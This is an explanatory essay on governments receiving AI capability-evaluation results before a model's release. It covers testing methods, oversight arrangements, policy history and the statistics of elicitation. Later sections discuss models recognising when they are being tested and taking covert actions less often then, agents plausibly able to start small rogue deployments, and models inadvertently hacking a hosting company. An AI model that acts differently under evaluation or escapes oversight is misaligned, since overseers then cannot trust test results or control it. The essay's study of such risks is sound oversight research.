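# Sharing AI capability-evaluation results with governments before release

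## Capability evaluations and four ways of involving a government

Before releasing a new model, an AI company usually tests it for abilities that could cause severe harm, such as breaking into a computer network or helping someone make a biological weapon. Since 2023, governments have asked to see the results or run their own tests before the model is released. The European Union requires part of this by law, while Britain and the United States rely mainly on agreements with the companies. The common terms for the practice ("sharing", "testing", "review" and "vetting") cover arrangements that differ in who gathers the evidence, who reads it and who decides when the model is released.

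A model's developer is the company that trains it and decides on its release. A frontier model is one at or near the highest level of general capability at the time, so a model can stop being one without changing.

### What a capability evaluation is

A capability evaluation tests what a model can do, which may be more than it will do for an ordinary user. Developers add safeguards (refusals, filters, monitoring and access limits) to prevent misuse, so a model that declines to write an attack program may still be able to write one. Testers who want to measure the ability therefore often ask for a reduced-safeguard version, in which the developer has weakened or removed the refusals and filters. They also use prompting, extra tools, fine-tuning (a short further round of training) and repeated attempts to bring out the most the model can do, which is called elicitation. Poor elicitation risks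 a false negative, in which the test misses a dangerous ability the model has.

A common cyber test is based on capture the flag, a hacking game. The tester sets up a program or small server with a flaw and hides a short string of characters, the flag, where only a successful break-in can reach it. The model gets a command line and an instruction to find the flag. It enters commands, reads the output and tries again until it submits the right string or runs out of attempts. Scoring only requires checking whether the string matches. Cybench, a benchmark that Andy Zhang and colleagues at Stanford University published in 2024, consists of 40 such tasks from human hacking competitions. Late that year the American government's testing institute, with its British counterpart, ran OpenAI's o1 model on 40 public challenges. o1 solved 45 percent of them, and the best comparison model solved 35 percent.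 The strongest models of 2026 solve nearly all tasks of this sort, so testers have turned to simulated company networks, where a model must complete a long series of steps to get from a compromised machine to a protected one.

Biology has no equivalent of a capture-the-flag exercise, and testing a model by having it make a pathogen would be too dangerous. One substitute is an uplift trial, which compares how well people do a task with and without the model's help. In a trial that Anthropic described in its system card for Claude Opus 4 (May 2025), participants had up to two days to draft a plan for acquiring a biological weapon. Some had only the internet, while others also had the model with its safeguards off. The internet group's plans earned 25 percent of the marks on average and the model group's earned 63 percent, about two and a half times as much. The gap is large, but each average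 had a margin of 13 points either way, and a written plan is far from a working weapon. The method is still unsettled. NIST's *Towards Best Practices for Evaluating SI-Driven Uplift* (2026) is a draft on which the American standards agency was seeking public comment in late November ("SI", for super intelligence, is the US government's new term for AI).

An evaluation score affects a release only once a developer or government has set a capability threshold, a level of measured ability at which something must happen. Anthropic's 2025 policy set one at the point where a model could significantly help a person with basic technical training to make or obtain, and then use, a biological or similar weapon. Beyond that point, the company had to tighten security and strengthen safeguards. The trial did not settle whether Claude Opus 4 had reached that point. Anthropic, which had set the threshold,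 run the trial and interpreted the result itself, said it could not rule this out and released the model with the stronger protections.

Governments can set thresholds too. Under Executive Order 14409, which President Trump signed on 2 June 2026, the director of the National Security Agency (NSA) decides which models have cyber abilities strong enough to count as "covered frontier models". The order provides for a classified benchmarking process to support that decision and contains no public definition of the term (*Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security*, Federal Register, 2026).

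Release means making a model available to people outside the developer, whether selected partners or the public. Partner and public releases can be weeks apart. OpenAI opened its GPT-5.6 models to a small group of partners on 26 June 2026 and set the public launch for 9 July, so a test that ended between those dates came after the partner release but before the public one. Executive Order 14409 is tied to the partner release. It invites developers to give the government access for up to 30 days before a covered model goes to other trusted partners.

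Internal use, meaning a developer's own use of a model it has not released, has no launch date from which to set a deadline for sharing results. In *What Should Be Done*, a June 2026 essay in the newsletter Hyperdimensional, a former White House staffer who was about to join OpenAI argued that oversight should also cover internal use. The leading developers plan to spend much of their computing power on having unreleased models do AI research, and a rule that begins at release would not cover any of that work.

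### Testing institutes and regulators

A testing institute is a public body that evaluates models but cannot itself impose rules. A regulator has legal power to demand information, impose conditions or penalise. The British government founded its testing institute in November 2023 as the AI Safety Institute and renamed it the AI Security Institute (UK AISI) in February 2025. It is part of the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology, and it tests models before release with their developers' agreement.

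Its American counterpart is part of NIST, the Commerce Department's measurement and standards agency. It began as the US AI Safety Institute, was renamed the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) in June 2025, and became CAISSI in autumn 2026, when a presidential order told agencies to write "super intelligence" instead of "artificial intelligence". Its remit, as listed in NIST's *Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI)*, covers voluntary agreements with developers and unclassified evaluations of risks such as cyberattack and biological and chemical weapons. It has no power to compel anyone.

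The EU AI Office is a regulator inside the European Commission, which alone enforces the AI Act's rules on general-purpose models, as the Institute for Law & AI's *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting—If We're Lucky* explains. The office can demand documents, evaluate a model itself and fine the developer. Developers may also sign a voluntary Code of Practice and follow it to show that they comply.

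### Reporting, testing, verification and approval

In reporting, the developer runs the evaluations and tells the government the results before release. The government sees only what the developer shares, and the developer decides when to launch. If a model failed most of its cyber tasks, an official cannot tell from the score alone whether the model lacked the ability or the testers failed to elicit it.

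In testing, government evaluators run the tests themselves, so they need access to the model. The government gets first-hand evidence, and the developer learns what the evaluators share with it. The developer doesn't have to wait for them to finish before releasing the model. By May 2026 CAISI had completed more than 40 evaluations, some on models that were still unreleased, according to NIST's *CAISI Signs Agreements Regarding Frontier AI National Security Testing*; developers frequently supplied versions with reduced safeguards or none.

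In verification, the developer runs the tests and someone else, who may be a public or private body, checks the results. The checker can rerun a sample of the tests, read the logs, and ask which version of the model the developer used and how many attempts it allowed. Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues write in *Expanding External Access to Frontier AI Models for Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (2026) that outsiders need details of this kind, such as whether the developer tested a fine-tuned variant, to interpret a reported score. Verification produces a judgement about the developer's evidence, and the government receives that judgement only if the checker reports to it.

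Approval means that the developer must wait for the government's consent before releasing a model. The other three arrangements are ways of providing evidence, and the government can base its decision on evidence from any of them. For example, an official could approve a model based only on the developer's report.

| Arrangement | Who produces the evidence | Who sees it before release | Does release wait for consent? |
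|---|---|---|---|
| Reporting | The developer | The government, as far as the developer hands it over | No |
| Testing | The government's evaluators | The government; the developer, as far as the evaluators pass it back | No |
| Verification | The developer, with a checker's judgement added | The checker, and whoever the checker reports to | No |
| Approval | Any of the above | The body that gives consent | Yes |

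A government can adopt the arrangements in the table one after another, but the definitions don't require this, and real cases tend to mix them or fall between them. Belfield (2024), in *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI*, sketched one such sequence: companies share their own safety results, then independent bodies run tests, and eventually regulators decide whether to authorise deployment.

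A system card is a developer's public report on a model's abilities, tests and safeguards. If a developer only publishes the card on launch day, the government learns its contents when everyone else does, which is publication. Sending the same document to officials in confidence a week earlier would be reporting. Some cards also describe tests that a government institute ran before launch. In those cases testing took place, and the card is only how the public learns of it.

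A government can also test a model without seeing the developer's own results. CAISI has assessed GLM-5.2, a model that the Chinese company Z.ai released in June 2026 with open weights. Anyone could download the trained model, so CAISI needed nothing from the company. An institute may also get to use a model before release but receive little else. Charnock and colleagues treat access to a model and information about it, including internal results, as separate things that a developer can grant or withhold independently. Either way, the government tests the model, but there is no reporting or verification. Testers who have not seen the developer's scores cannot be swayed by them, which is an advantage. But if the two sides got different answers, neither will find out. Charnock and colleagues expect evaluators who see internal results and methods to catch blind spots and badly set thresholds.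 They base this on earlier literature and expert discussion rather than a direct comparison of the two set-ups, but it is hard to see how else a discrepancy could come to light.

In a newer arrangement, an outside auditor reports to the company. On 29 September 2026 President Trump and six AI companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, a voluntary agreement on internal controls, audits and board oversight (Mascellino, 2026, *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*). Each company undertakes to have an external auditor or evaluator assess whether its controls and monitoring work, and to have an independent committee of its board receive the findings. The accord establishes no common government-appointed auditor and no single test method, as Business Standard's *US AI accord* notes. The audits verify the company's controls more than its capability scores,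 and the president's signature on the accord does not give officials access to the findings. *Towards Evidence-Based Frontier AI Safety* (Federation of American Scientists, 2026) proposes an arrangement that would give officials access. Research centres that the US government already funds, such as MIT Lincoln Laboratory, would act as assessors between the developers and the agencies that decide which models are covered.

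A review can also be voluntary on paper but one that a company feels unable to refuse. Executive Order 14409 disclaims any authority for mandatory licensing or preclearance of new models. Ten days after it was signed, the Commerce Department put export controls on two Anthropic models, which took them off the market. Later that month, OpenAI limited the first release of GPT-5.6 at the government's request, and the wide launch followed further testing by CAISI. In Axios' *Scoop* (2026), a source described the outcome as a green light from the administration, and a White House official replied, "No such permission is required or granted." The former White House staffer in Hyperdimensional had concluded in June that the administration had created a de facto licensing system, and the Center for American Progress' *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System* later reached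 the same conclusion.

Both sides can be right, because one is describing the law and the other what happened. No published rule made it unlawful to launch GPT-5.6 without consent, but the launch waited until the government had stopped asking for limits. Since approval, as defined above, depends on whether release waits for consent, this one release came under approval in practice, regardless of the order's text. That reading is weakest on OpenAI's motive for waiting. The Center for American Progress is certain that OpenAI took note of what had happened to Anthropic. This is an inference, though a natural one, since the department that restricted Anthropic's models also houses CAISI. OpenAI's stated reason was that a short limited preview was the strongest path to a broad launch, and it added that such a process should not become the long-term default. If the company could have launched in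 full on 26 June without repercussions, the right label would be testing, with the delay a voluntary concession.

### From 2023 to 2026

- 21 July 2023: seven companies, among them Anthropic, Google, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI, promise the White House to have their models tested internally and externally before release. Eight more, including Adobe, IBM and Nvidia, make similar commitments in September.
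- 30 October 2023: President Biden signs Executive Order 14110, which requires developers of the largest models to report safety-test results to the federal government.
- 1–2 November 2023: governments and developers meet at Bletchley Park in England for the first AI Safety Summit. Britain and the United States announce their institutes, and leading developers agree to government testing before release.
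- 21–22 May 2024: at the Seoul summit, sixteen companies sign the Frontier AI Safety Commitments and promise to set thresholds for severe risks.
- August 2024: the EU AI Act enters into force, and the American institute signs testing agreements with OpenAI and Anthropic.
- 20 January 2025: President Trump rescinds Executive Order 14110.
- 2 August 2025: the AI Act's duties for developers of general-purpose models begin to apply.
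- 5 May 2026: CAISI announces agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI.
- 2 June 2026: President Trump signs Executive Order 14409. Restrictions on Anthropic's and OpenAI's newest models follow within the month.
- Early August 2026: the administration completes the voluntary framework that the order called for and, as Fortune (2026) reports, does not plan to publish it.
- 29 September 2026: six companies sign the White House Accord on Super Intelligence.

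## The argument for informing governments before release

Behind the laws, orders and agreements of 2023 to 2026 stands an argument with five premises. In plain form it runs:

1. Developers know things about their models that governments do not.
2. Some harms are irreversible after release, above all when the developer publishes the model's weights, the numbers that make up the trained model.
3. Governments can do things with the information that developers cannot, such as patching public systems, warning other states or setting a result beside classified knowledge of threats.
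4. Evaluation results are informative, so that a worrying result makes danger more likely and a clean one makes it less likely.
5. The government can understand the results and act on them.

If all five premises hold, a government should have the evaluation results, or the model itself, before release. A person can accept all five and still think release should not have to wait for the government's consent.

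### The proposals of 2021 to 2024

The argument began as a complaint that new AI technologies were surprising governments. In *Why and How Governments Should Monitor AI Development*, Whittlestone and Clark (2021) observed that technologies such as facial recognition and deepfakes had caught governments off guard despite spending years in research. They proposed that governments build their own teams to track research, test products on the market and give early warning. One example they drew on was a 2019 audit in which NIST tested more than a hundred facial recognition systems and found large differences in accuracy between demographic groups. A footnote limits the monitoring to what an ordinary customer could obtain, without privileged access to companies' internal information, so this was mainly a proposal for watching the market. They predicted that if governments did nothing, new systems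 would keep surprising policymakers and lead to hurried, badly informed laws.

*Frontier AI Regulation* (Anderljung, Barnhart and colleagues, 2023) moved the point of intervention to before release. Its 24 authors included Whittlestone and several people who worked at OpenAI, Google DeepMind or Microsoft. The paper gave three reasons for special rules: dangerous abilities can appear without warning, safeguards on a released model can fail, and models spread quickly. It called for safety standards, for registration and reporting to show regulators what was under development, and for enforcement. Enforcement could extend to requiring a licence to release a model, or even to train one, but only for the riskiest activities and only where lighter rules seemed inadequate.

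*Responsible Reporting for Frontier AI Development* (Kolt, Anderljung and colleagues, 2024) proposed what a report should contain and who should get it. Details of training, such as data and computing power, would go only to the government. Test results, incidents and evidence of dangerous abilities would also go to independent experts and to other developers that filed reports of their own. The proposal left the timing open, suggesting that reports might be due a fixed number of days before release or whenever a model crossed some threshold. *Pre-Deployment Information Sharing* (Pistillo and Stix, 2024) criticized companies for often sharing information about abilities only at deployment, and recommended passing on early warning signs as soon as internal tests found them.

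Governments have since tried parts of these proposals. The British and American institutes resemble the public measuring teams of the 2021 proposal, except that they get privileged access. President Biden's 2023 order required reporting for models trained with more than 10<sup>26</sup> computing operations, until President Trump rescinded it. California's SB 53, a 2025 law, asks for less than Kolt and colleagues wanted, which was evaluation results together with the underlying code and data. According to *Internal Deployment Gaps in AI Regulation* (Kwon and Casper, 2026), the law requires developers to give the state confidential summaries of risk without the evaluation data, and it provides no independent verification. The United States, Britain and the European Union have not enacted the licence.

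### What developers know

Belfield recalls that, until recently, governments learned of a new model when the company announced it or chose to tell them sooner. The starkest worry, raised in *The Closing Window* (2026), is that a company could train and release a catastrophically dangerous model without officials knowing it existed. That seems unlikely where developers have signed testing agreements, but officials there still lack the detail behind the evaluation scores.

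A sceptic can accept that the gap exists but question whether it matters, since a developer that finds a dangerous ability already has to consider lawsuits, customers and its reputation, and has usually published a safety policy. Developers also sometimes volunteer bad news. In December 2026 OpenAI and Anthropic disclosed that they had alerted the US government, apparently voluntarily, to encryption weaknesses that their unreleased models had found.

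A company bears most of the cost of holding back a model but only part of the damage if the release goes wrong. Published policies do little to correct this. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray et al., 2025) scored the policies of twelve companies against 65 criteria adapted from industries such as aviation and nuclear power. The median score was 18 percent, and the highest, Anthropic's, was 34 percent. Most of the policies use phrases like "may consider" for the most important decisions, including whether to pause development, and several measure risk relative to competitors, so one company's lapse can lower the standard for the others. The scores measure what the policies promise, and companies may do better or worse in practice. Criteria drawn from industries like nuclear power were also bound to be hard on a young one. Still, officials without access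 to a company have little else to judge it by. Even a company that has the information may respond slowly. OpenAI acknowledged in August 2026 that it could have reacted sooner to prevent its models' inadvertent hack of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models (The Philadelphia Inquirer, 2026).

A second doubt about this premise is that the developer may not know either. Anderljung and colleagues point out that, long after release, users discovered that simply asking a model to reason step by step made it much better at some problems. Because a company cannot report an ability it has not found, this weakens the case for relying on developers' reports and strengthens the case for government tests, which may find abilities the company's own testers missed.

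### What release makes permanent

In February 2023 Meta gave approved researchers access to the weights of its language model LLaMA. Within a week, according to Anderljung and colleagues, people had posted the weights on several websites in breach of the terms. Meta cannot recall the copies, and anyone who has the weights can retrain the model to remove its refusals. Anderljung and colleagues compare the situation to a software flaw, which researchers keep quiet until the affected company has had time to issue a patch.

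Many of the strongest models run only on their developers' servers, though, so their release can be partial. When OpenAI announced in September 2026 that its Astra model had reached a "critical" cybersecurity threshold, it planned a broad launch in which only trusted testers would at first get the strongest cyber abilities, according to Axios' *OpenAI gets cautious as Anthropic courts customers ahead of IPOs* (2026). A developer that sees misuse can close accounts, tighten filters or withdraw the model. METR, a non-profit that evaluates models for dangerous abilities, accepts in *AI models can be dangerous before public deployment* that taking a model off its public interface ends the risk of outsiders misusing it there.

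Withdrawing a model does not undo what happened while it was available. An intruder who used it to steal records keeps the records. Others can also reproduce some of a hosted model's abilities by training their own models on its answers. Stanford researchers did so with an OpenAI model in 2023 for less than $600, although later work suggests that the copy fell well short of the original.

The objection is partly right. When a hosted model is released in stages, officials who get the results after the partner release but before the public one lose some of the benefit of advance notice, though far less than officials who get them after a model's weights are public. The argument's premise is strongest for open-weight models. That is awkward for the whole practice, because some developers who publish weights, such as Z.ai, are beyond the reach of British and American agreements.

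### Harm before release

Release may also be the wrong time to check a model. METR lists three dangers that exist as soon as a company has a powerful model: outsiders may steal it, employees may misuse it, and the model, while working as an agent inside the company, may pursue aims that nobody gave it. A test shortly before release does little to prevent theft, and it comes too late for the other two dangers if staff have been using the model for months. Training is also harder to undo than release, because a company can shut down a public service, but someone can steal the trained weights as long as they exist.

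Kwon and Casper add that the internal version of a model is often the more dangerous one. Companies use versions that comply with any request, and may let them read private code, change experiments and start training runs. Outsiders can learn about a public model from user reports, press coverage and competitors' tests, but they learn about an internal one only from what the company discloses. *AI Behind Closed Doors* (April 2025) described governance of internal deployment as apparently absent. California and New York now require quarterly summaries of internal use, but Kwon and Casper note that neither law defines "extensively", the word that determines coverage. They also found that a federal bill introduced in 2025 would let regulators enforce its rules only on systems that a company releases.

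A pilot in early 2026 showed that outsiders can examine AI systems before release. For METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*, Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI gave METR access to their most capable internal models, including the models' raw written reasoning, and to private information about how staff used and monitored them. METR asked whether agents inside these companies could start a "rogue deployment", a set of agents running without human knowledge or permission. It concluded that they plausibly had the means, motive and opportunity to start small ones, but could not have made them highly robust against security measures. It expected that robustness to grow substantially within months. The pilot assessed companies at intervals instead of assessing models at launch, which suits a risk that arises from internal use. But any company could have withdrawn without public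 notice, and each could redact information it had shared.

This is consistent with the five premises, but it shows that "before release" is too late for some of the harm the argument is about. The same reasoning supports telling a government before a company puts a model into wide internal use. METR calls testing before release likely necessary, though insufficient.

### What a government can add

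A developer can warn software makers directly, so the third premise needs a case in which the government did something more. The clearest so far is from December 2026, after AI companies had privately told the US government about previously unknown weaknesses in present-day encryption. On 2 December the National Security Agency called on operators of sensitive military and intelligence networks to "immediately accelerate" their move to newer standards, according to Hindustan Times' *NSA Urges Immediate Cryptographic Upgrade, Citing AI and Quantum Advances*. An AI company has no authority over military networks, and it would struggle to judge which encrypted secrets a rival state has already stolen and stored. American officials also briefed Britain's cybersecurity agency, which confirmed that the discovery was new and valid.

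Business Today's *OpenAI, Anthropic uncover encryption weaknesses in cryptography using unreleased AI* reports that both companies did a good deal on their own. They brought forward the upgrade of their own systems to the first half of 2027, restricted access to the findings and withheld their methods. American agencies said that the advances posed no "immediate and widespread threat", so the episode is better evidence that the channel between companies and governments works than that it averted a disaster. The companies also shared a particular flaw, which is much easier to act on than an evaluation score, because an agency that learns a model solved nine cyber tasks in ten still doesn't know which system to fix.

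Evaluation results can be useful to people who know things the developer does not. Kolt and colleagues expect that national-security specialists who receive a report of new cyber or biological abilities in a model will propose further tests or other measures.

### How much a result is worth

An example with invented figures shows how the premises work together. Suppose that 5 percent of new models are dangerous and that releasing a dangerous one causes a loss of 100, in arbitrary units. Delaying any model causes a loss of 8, but delaying a dangerous one prevents the loss of 100 because others use the time to prepare. Without a test to identify the dangerous models, releasing every model causes an average loss of 5 per model (5 percent of 100) and delaying every model causes a loss of 8 per model, so it is better to release.

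Suppose a test flags 80 percent of dangerous models, its sensitivity, and wrongly flags 10 percent of safe ones. If 50 of 1,000 models are dangerous, the test flags 40 of them and 95 safe models. Delaying all 135 causes a loss of 1,080, and the ten dangerous models the test misses cause a loss of 1,000. The total loss is 2,080, or about 2.1 per model.

| Policy (invented figures, per 1,000 models) | Dangerous models released | Safe models delayed | Average cost per model |
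|---|---|---|---|
| Release everything | 50 | 0 | 5.0 |
| Delay everything | 0 | 950 | 8.0 |
| Delay what an 80% test flags | 10 | 95 | 2.1 |
| Delay what a 30% test flags | 35 | 95 | 4.4 |
| Run either test, but nobody acts | 50 | 0 | 5.0 |

At 30 percent sensitivity the test saves only about 0.6 per model, and below about 17 percent it is better to ignore its alarms. A clean result from the weak test lowers the chance that a model is dangerous only from 5 percent to about 4, whereas a clean result from the stronger test lowers it to about 1. Real sensitivities are unknown, and elicitation, test design and the model's behaviour can all distort a result. *The Closing Window*, which argues for compulsory capability reports, acknowledges that benchmarks often miss important abilities. Kolt and colleagues warn that a legal duty to disclose test results could deter some developers from testing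 rigorously, since a company that has not tested rigorously has less to report. They suggest legal protection for companies that report, and penalties for negligent or deliberate misreporting.

The same figures help answer sceptics who trust developers to act. Suppose the developer bears the full delay cost of 8 but only 20 of the loss of 100. When the stronger test raises an alarm, the model has roughly a 30 percent chance of being dangerous, so the developer expects to lose about 6 by releasing it and 8 by waiting. It therefore releases the model. The average cost is still 5, even though the test is good and the developer knows the result.

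Delay has downsides that a single number hides. Signatories of an August 2026 open letter said AI was already giving defenders new ways to fix old weaknesses, The Philadelphia Inquirer reported. Holding back a capable model therefore also holds back a tool for repair. Competitors may gain while a careful company waits, and OpenAI and Anthropic stressed in their December statement that American firms are not alone in advancing these capabilities. If the harm from delay were 30 instead of 8, acting on the stronger test's alarms would no longer be worthwhile.

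Informing a government need not delay a release. Suppose officials cannot hold up a release but can spend 2 on preparations for each flagged model, which halves the damage if the model is dangerous. The average loss is then about 3.3, worse than with a delay but clearly better than 5. Giving trusted defenders early access, as OpenAI planned with Astra, also reduces the loss from waiting.

### Whether officials can act

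The bottom row of the table shows the case where the fifth premise fails and the gain is zero, however good the test. The gain can even be negative if recipients leak what they receive, since a detailed account of a model's dangerous abilities is useful to criminals too. Kolt and colleagues therefore say that a government recipient should be able to keep information secure, understand it, respond with adequate resources and legal authority, and do so impartially. They call this combination a new "muscle" for governments and suggest sending cyber and biological reports to different agencies instead of one general office.

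Anderljung and colleagues fear that regulators without enough expert staff will come to depend on the companies they oversee. More funding and hiring would help, but would not be enough to ensure that governments can use evaluation results. Whittlestone and Clark foresaw that a government might set up a competent "measurement body" with no real connection to the officials who make decisions. They proposed starting with small pilot projects, each meeting a policy need that particular officials already had.

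## What an evaluation result shows and how it can mislead

Officials can misread an evaluation result and act on it. In a made-up example, a developer reports to a government that its model solved 10 of 40 hacking tasks, below the developer's threshold of 15, and that it therefore assesses the model's cyber risk as low. The count may be accurate and the conclusion still wrong, because the conclusion also depends on the choice of tasks, the version of the model, the elicitation, the scoring, the human results used for comparison, the threshold, and the reasoning used to infer risk from the score.

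### From tasks to a verdict

Evaluation tasks are substitutes for the real-world uses that cause concern. A test may measure whether a model can find flags in a hacking game, when the worry is that someone will use the model to break into a hospital. NIST observes that claims about an ability, such as mathematical reasoning, often don't match what the benchmark measured, such as accuracy at answering maths problems. The gap is wider in chemistry and biology, where testers cannot safely ask a model to do the dangerous task itself. WMDP-Chem, a public test, uses multiple-choice questions as a proxy for hazardous chemical knowledge.

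The tasks are also only a sample. NIST distinguishes accuracy on the questions in a benchmark from accuracy on similar questions in general, as Jamison (2026) explains in *NIST Publishes New Guidance to Strengthen AI Benchmark Evaluations*. In the invented report, the model solved 25 percent of the 40 tasks. If those tasks are a random sample of their kind, its success rate on all such tasks could plausibly be anywhere from 14 to 40 percent, a range that includes the threshold of 37.5 percent (15 tasks in 40).

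The version tested matters because a developer may keep training a model after testing it, and because safeguards change how it responds. In *STREAM (ChemBio)*, McCaslin, Alaga and colleagues (2025) warn that a developer who reports results only for a version with safeguards makes the model look less dangerous than it will be once users find jailbreaks (prompts that get around its refusals).

A score also depends on how testers obtain the model's answers. The *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) explains that when the developer tested Beam on WMDP-Chem, the testers ended each question with the cue "Answer:" and took whichever of the letters A to D the model rated most likely to come next. The model cannot refuse under this method, which removes one cause of misleadingly low scores. However, it also has no chance to work through the problem before answering, which may lower the score.

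The models in the Beam comparison scored between 58.6 and 78.2 percent. Random guessing gives 25 percent, and human experts score 43.3 percent according to *Frontier AI Risk Management Framework in Practice* (2025). The paper treats the models' lead as a sign of widespread access to dual-use chemical knowledge (knowledge with both peaceful and harmful uses). That is a fair reading of a knowledge test, but beating chemists at multiple-choice questions does not show that a model could guide a novice through laboratory work.

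A developer can also compare its model with other models instead of with people. The Beam report rates the model's contribution to biological-weapons capability as "immaterial relative to the open-weight baseline", meaning compared with models that anyone can download. This may well be right, but each strong open-weight model raises the baseline, which makes the next release look safer even if the total danger has grown.

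Safety policies usually describe thresholds in words, and someone has to pick a test score to represent those words. If the cut-off is 15 tasks and a model solves 10, its score is below the threshold, but the model has still reached the threshold if it can do what the policy describes and the test missed it.

*The Evaluation Differential (2026)* uses three terms from measurement theory to describe where this can go wrong. Construct validity is about whether the test measures the intended ability, ecological validity is about whether the test setting resembles real use, and inference validity is about what conclusions the score supports. The word "so" in the invented sentence is a claim of inference validity, but the sentence gives no support for it.

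### How many attempts are enough

Testers can miss an ability by chance alone. If a model succeeds at a task on 5 percent of attempts, a tester who makes 10 attempts has about a 60 percent chance (0.95<sup>10</sup>) of seeing only failures. With 100 attempts, that chance falls to 0.6 percent. In general, if the success rate is *p* and the tester makes *n* attempts, the chance of seeing only failures is (1 − *p*)<sup>*n*</sup>.

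| True success rate per attempt | Chance of a success in 10 attempts | In 100 attempts | In 1,000 attempts |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 40% | 99.4% | nearly 100% |
| 1% | 10% | 63% | nearly 100% |
| 0.1% | 1% | 10% | 63% |

The same formula shows what a tester can conclude from a run of failures. After zero successes in *n* attempts, the highest success rate compatible with the result, at the usual 95 percent confidence, is the *p* for which (1 − *p*)<sup>*n*</sup> equals 0.05. For large *n* this is close to 3/*n*, which statisticians call the rule of three. A hundred failures rule out success rates above about 3 percent, and a thousand rule out rates above about 0.3 percent. Ten failures, too few for the rule to be accurate, leave open a rate as high as 26 percent.

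The number of attempts therefore affects a test's sensitivity, which was the difference between the strong and weak tests in the earlier example of 1,000 models. If a model succeeds on 5 percent of attempts, 32 attempts give an 80 percent chance of at least one success, matching the strong test, while 7 attempts give a 30 percent chance, matching the weak one. A developer who stops at 7 to save money or time turns a good test into a poor one, and the word "unsolved" in the report doesn't show how many attempts were made.

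The arithmetic for repeated attempts assumes that they are independent and equally likely to succeed. If the model makes the same mistake every time, more attempts add little, and the tester needs different prompts or tools. A low success rate is also much less reassuring for hacking than for biology, because an attacker can recognise a success more easily. Someone trying to break into a server knows at once when an attempt has worked and can quickly discard 99 failures, while someone with 100 laboratory protocols, of which one is correct, has to test them one by one.

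### Weak elicitation

Running more attempts with a poor set-up mostly repeats the same underestimate of the model's ability. Small weaknesses also compound when a task has many steps. If a model gets each of ten steps right 90 percent of the time, it completes the whole task on about 35 percent of attempts. If clumsy tools or a badly worded prompt lower its success rate to 80 percent per step, it completes the task on about 11 percent of attempts.

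A prompt that works well on one model may fail on another. In *EvalDetectBench*, Li, Ochwang'i and colleagues (2026), a team that included two researchers from UK AISI, studied how well models can tell tests from real use. They found that prompts chosen because they drew out this ability in one model could do little better than chance on others. Earlier researchers had picked five questions that suited one OpenAI model and used them on every model. When Li and colleagues searched for the best questions for each model, scores rose for some models and hardly changed for others, and nobody could have predicted which models the fixed questions would underrate.

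An evaluation can also understate a model's capabilities when a developer or institute reuses last year's test set-up to keep scores comparable. Comparable scores help track progress, but a safety decision depends on the most a model can do. Deeper access, such as a version with reduced safeguards or the ability to fine-tune the model, gives testers more ways to find that limit.

### Leaked and saturated tests

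Developers train models on large amounts of text, which may include the questions and answers of public tests. A model that has seen the answers can score well without having the ability the test is meant to measure, so leaks usually make a model look more capable than it is. Models that can search the web may find the answers during the test. *The Evaluation Differential* discusses a model that recognised a benchmark and retrieved its answer key, and notes that the model's score then partly measured its skill at web research. Familiarity with a test of whether a model refuses harmful requests can make the model look safer than it is.

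Other tests fail because they have become too easy. In *Interpreting Dual-Use Biology Benchmarks for Frontier AI*, Ellison, Lee and colleagues (2026) examined biology benchmarks with item response theory, a method from educational testing that estimates how well each question separates stronger from weaker candidates. They found that many tasks no longer separate the models at all, and that recent gains came mostly on the difficult tasks they expect to matter for real-world risk.

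A total score can hide large gains on hard questions. Suppose a test has 80 easy questions, which every recent model solves, and 20 hard ones, of which last year's model solved 4 and this year's solves 12. The total rises from 84 to 92, which looks like modest progress, but the score on the hard questions, the ones that matter, has tripled. If the strongest existing models already score near the maximum, the test cannot rule out a dangerous capability in a new model, because it has no harder questions left for the model to fail.

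Governments can respond with their own tests. Scale AI built DualChem with the American testing institute, and the government chose the subject. DualChem has 600 chemistry questions written by experts and reviewed by specialists with doctoral-level knowledge. In FedScoop's *Scale publishes first AI benchmark through CAISSI partnership*, Scale's head of policy, Max Fenkell, said models learn and overfit to widely distributed tests, so the partners made sure no model had seen these questions. *NIST unveils new AI evaluation platform* (Kelley, 2026) describes another NIST project that grades models on exclusive data.

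Most of the questions in DualChem are ambiguous and could come from either a chemist with a legitimate purpose or someone planning harm. Scale tested roughly 30 frontier models, which were generally about 50 percent accurate, while the best reached about 67 percent. The models' danger ratings differed considerably from the experts'. Models usually answered questions even when they had flagged them as dual-use. Madhu Sehwag, who led the research at Scale, had expected models to answer less often as the risk rose and the benefit fell, but found no such pattern. A developer's evidence that its model can spot dangerous questions therefore doesn't show that the model withholds the answers.

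Keeping the questions private guards against leaks. To turn a score of 67 percent into a judgement about a release, officials still need a human score for comparison and a threshold. Outside scientists also cannot check a private test for bad questions. Testing a hosted model normally means sending the questions to the developer's servers, so how long they stay private depends partly on the developer.

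### Models that recognise a test

Even a well-designed evaluation can mislead if the model responds differently in a test than in ordinary use. Li and colleagues gave 12 models 746 transcripts, 413 from evaluations and 333 from real use, and asked which were which. Each model's score was the chance that it would rate a random test transcript as more test-like than a random real one, so guessing gives 0.5 and perfect sorting gives 1. The models scored between 0.76 and 0.89, and the newest model from each of Anthropic, OpenAI and Google did better than its predecessors.

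The study shows what models can tell when asked, but not how often they consider the matter unprompted or whether it affects what they do. The exact scores also depend on the comparison material. Transcripts written by Anthropic's Claude models looked more like real use to every model than transcripts written by OpenAI's or Google's models, and Li and colleagues had to correct for this.

Evidence on whether awareness of being tested changes a model's behaviour is mixed. In work by OpenAI and the evaluation group Apollo Research, models took covert actions less often when their reasoning included the idea that they were being tested. But *A Model Organism for Studying Unverbalized Evaluation Awareness* (2026) cites a finding by Knecht and colleagues that awareness had at most a small effect on the answers of open-weight reasoning models. The two groups studied different models and kinds of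 behaviour, so both results may be right. Officials therefore cannot assume that a finding about one model applies to another.

Testers can search a model's written reasoning for signs that it knows it is being tested, but this gives only a lower limit on how often it knows. Anthropic reported that one of its 2025 models mentioned being tested in 20 percent of cases early in training and 80 percent later. Models that do not write out their reasoning mention it less than 1 percent of the time, and Li and colleagues see no obvious sign that these models are unaware. A log with no such remarks is therefore weak evidence that the model believed it was in real use.

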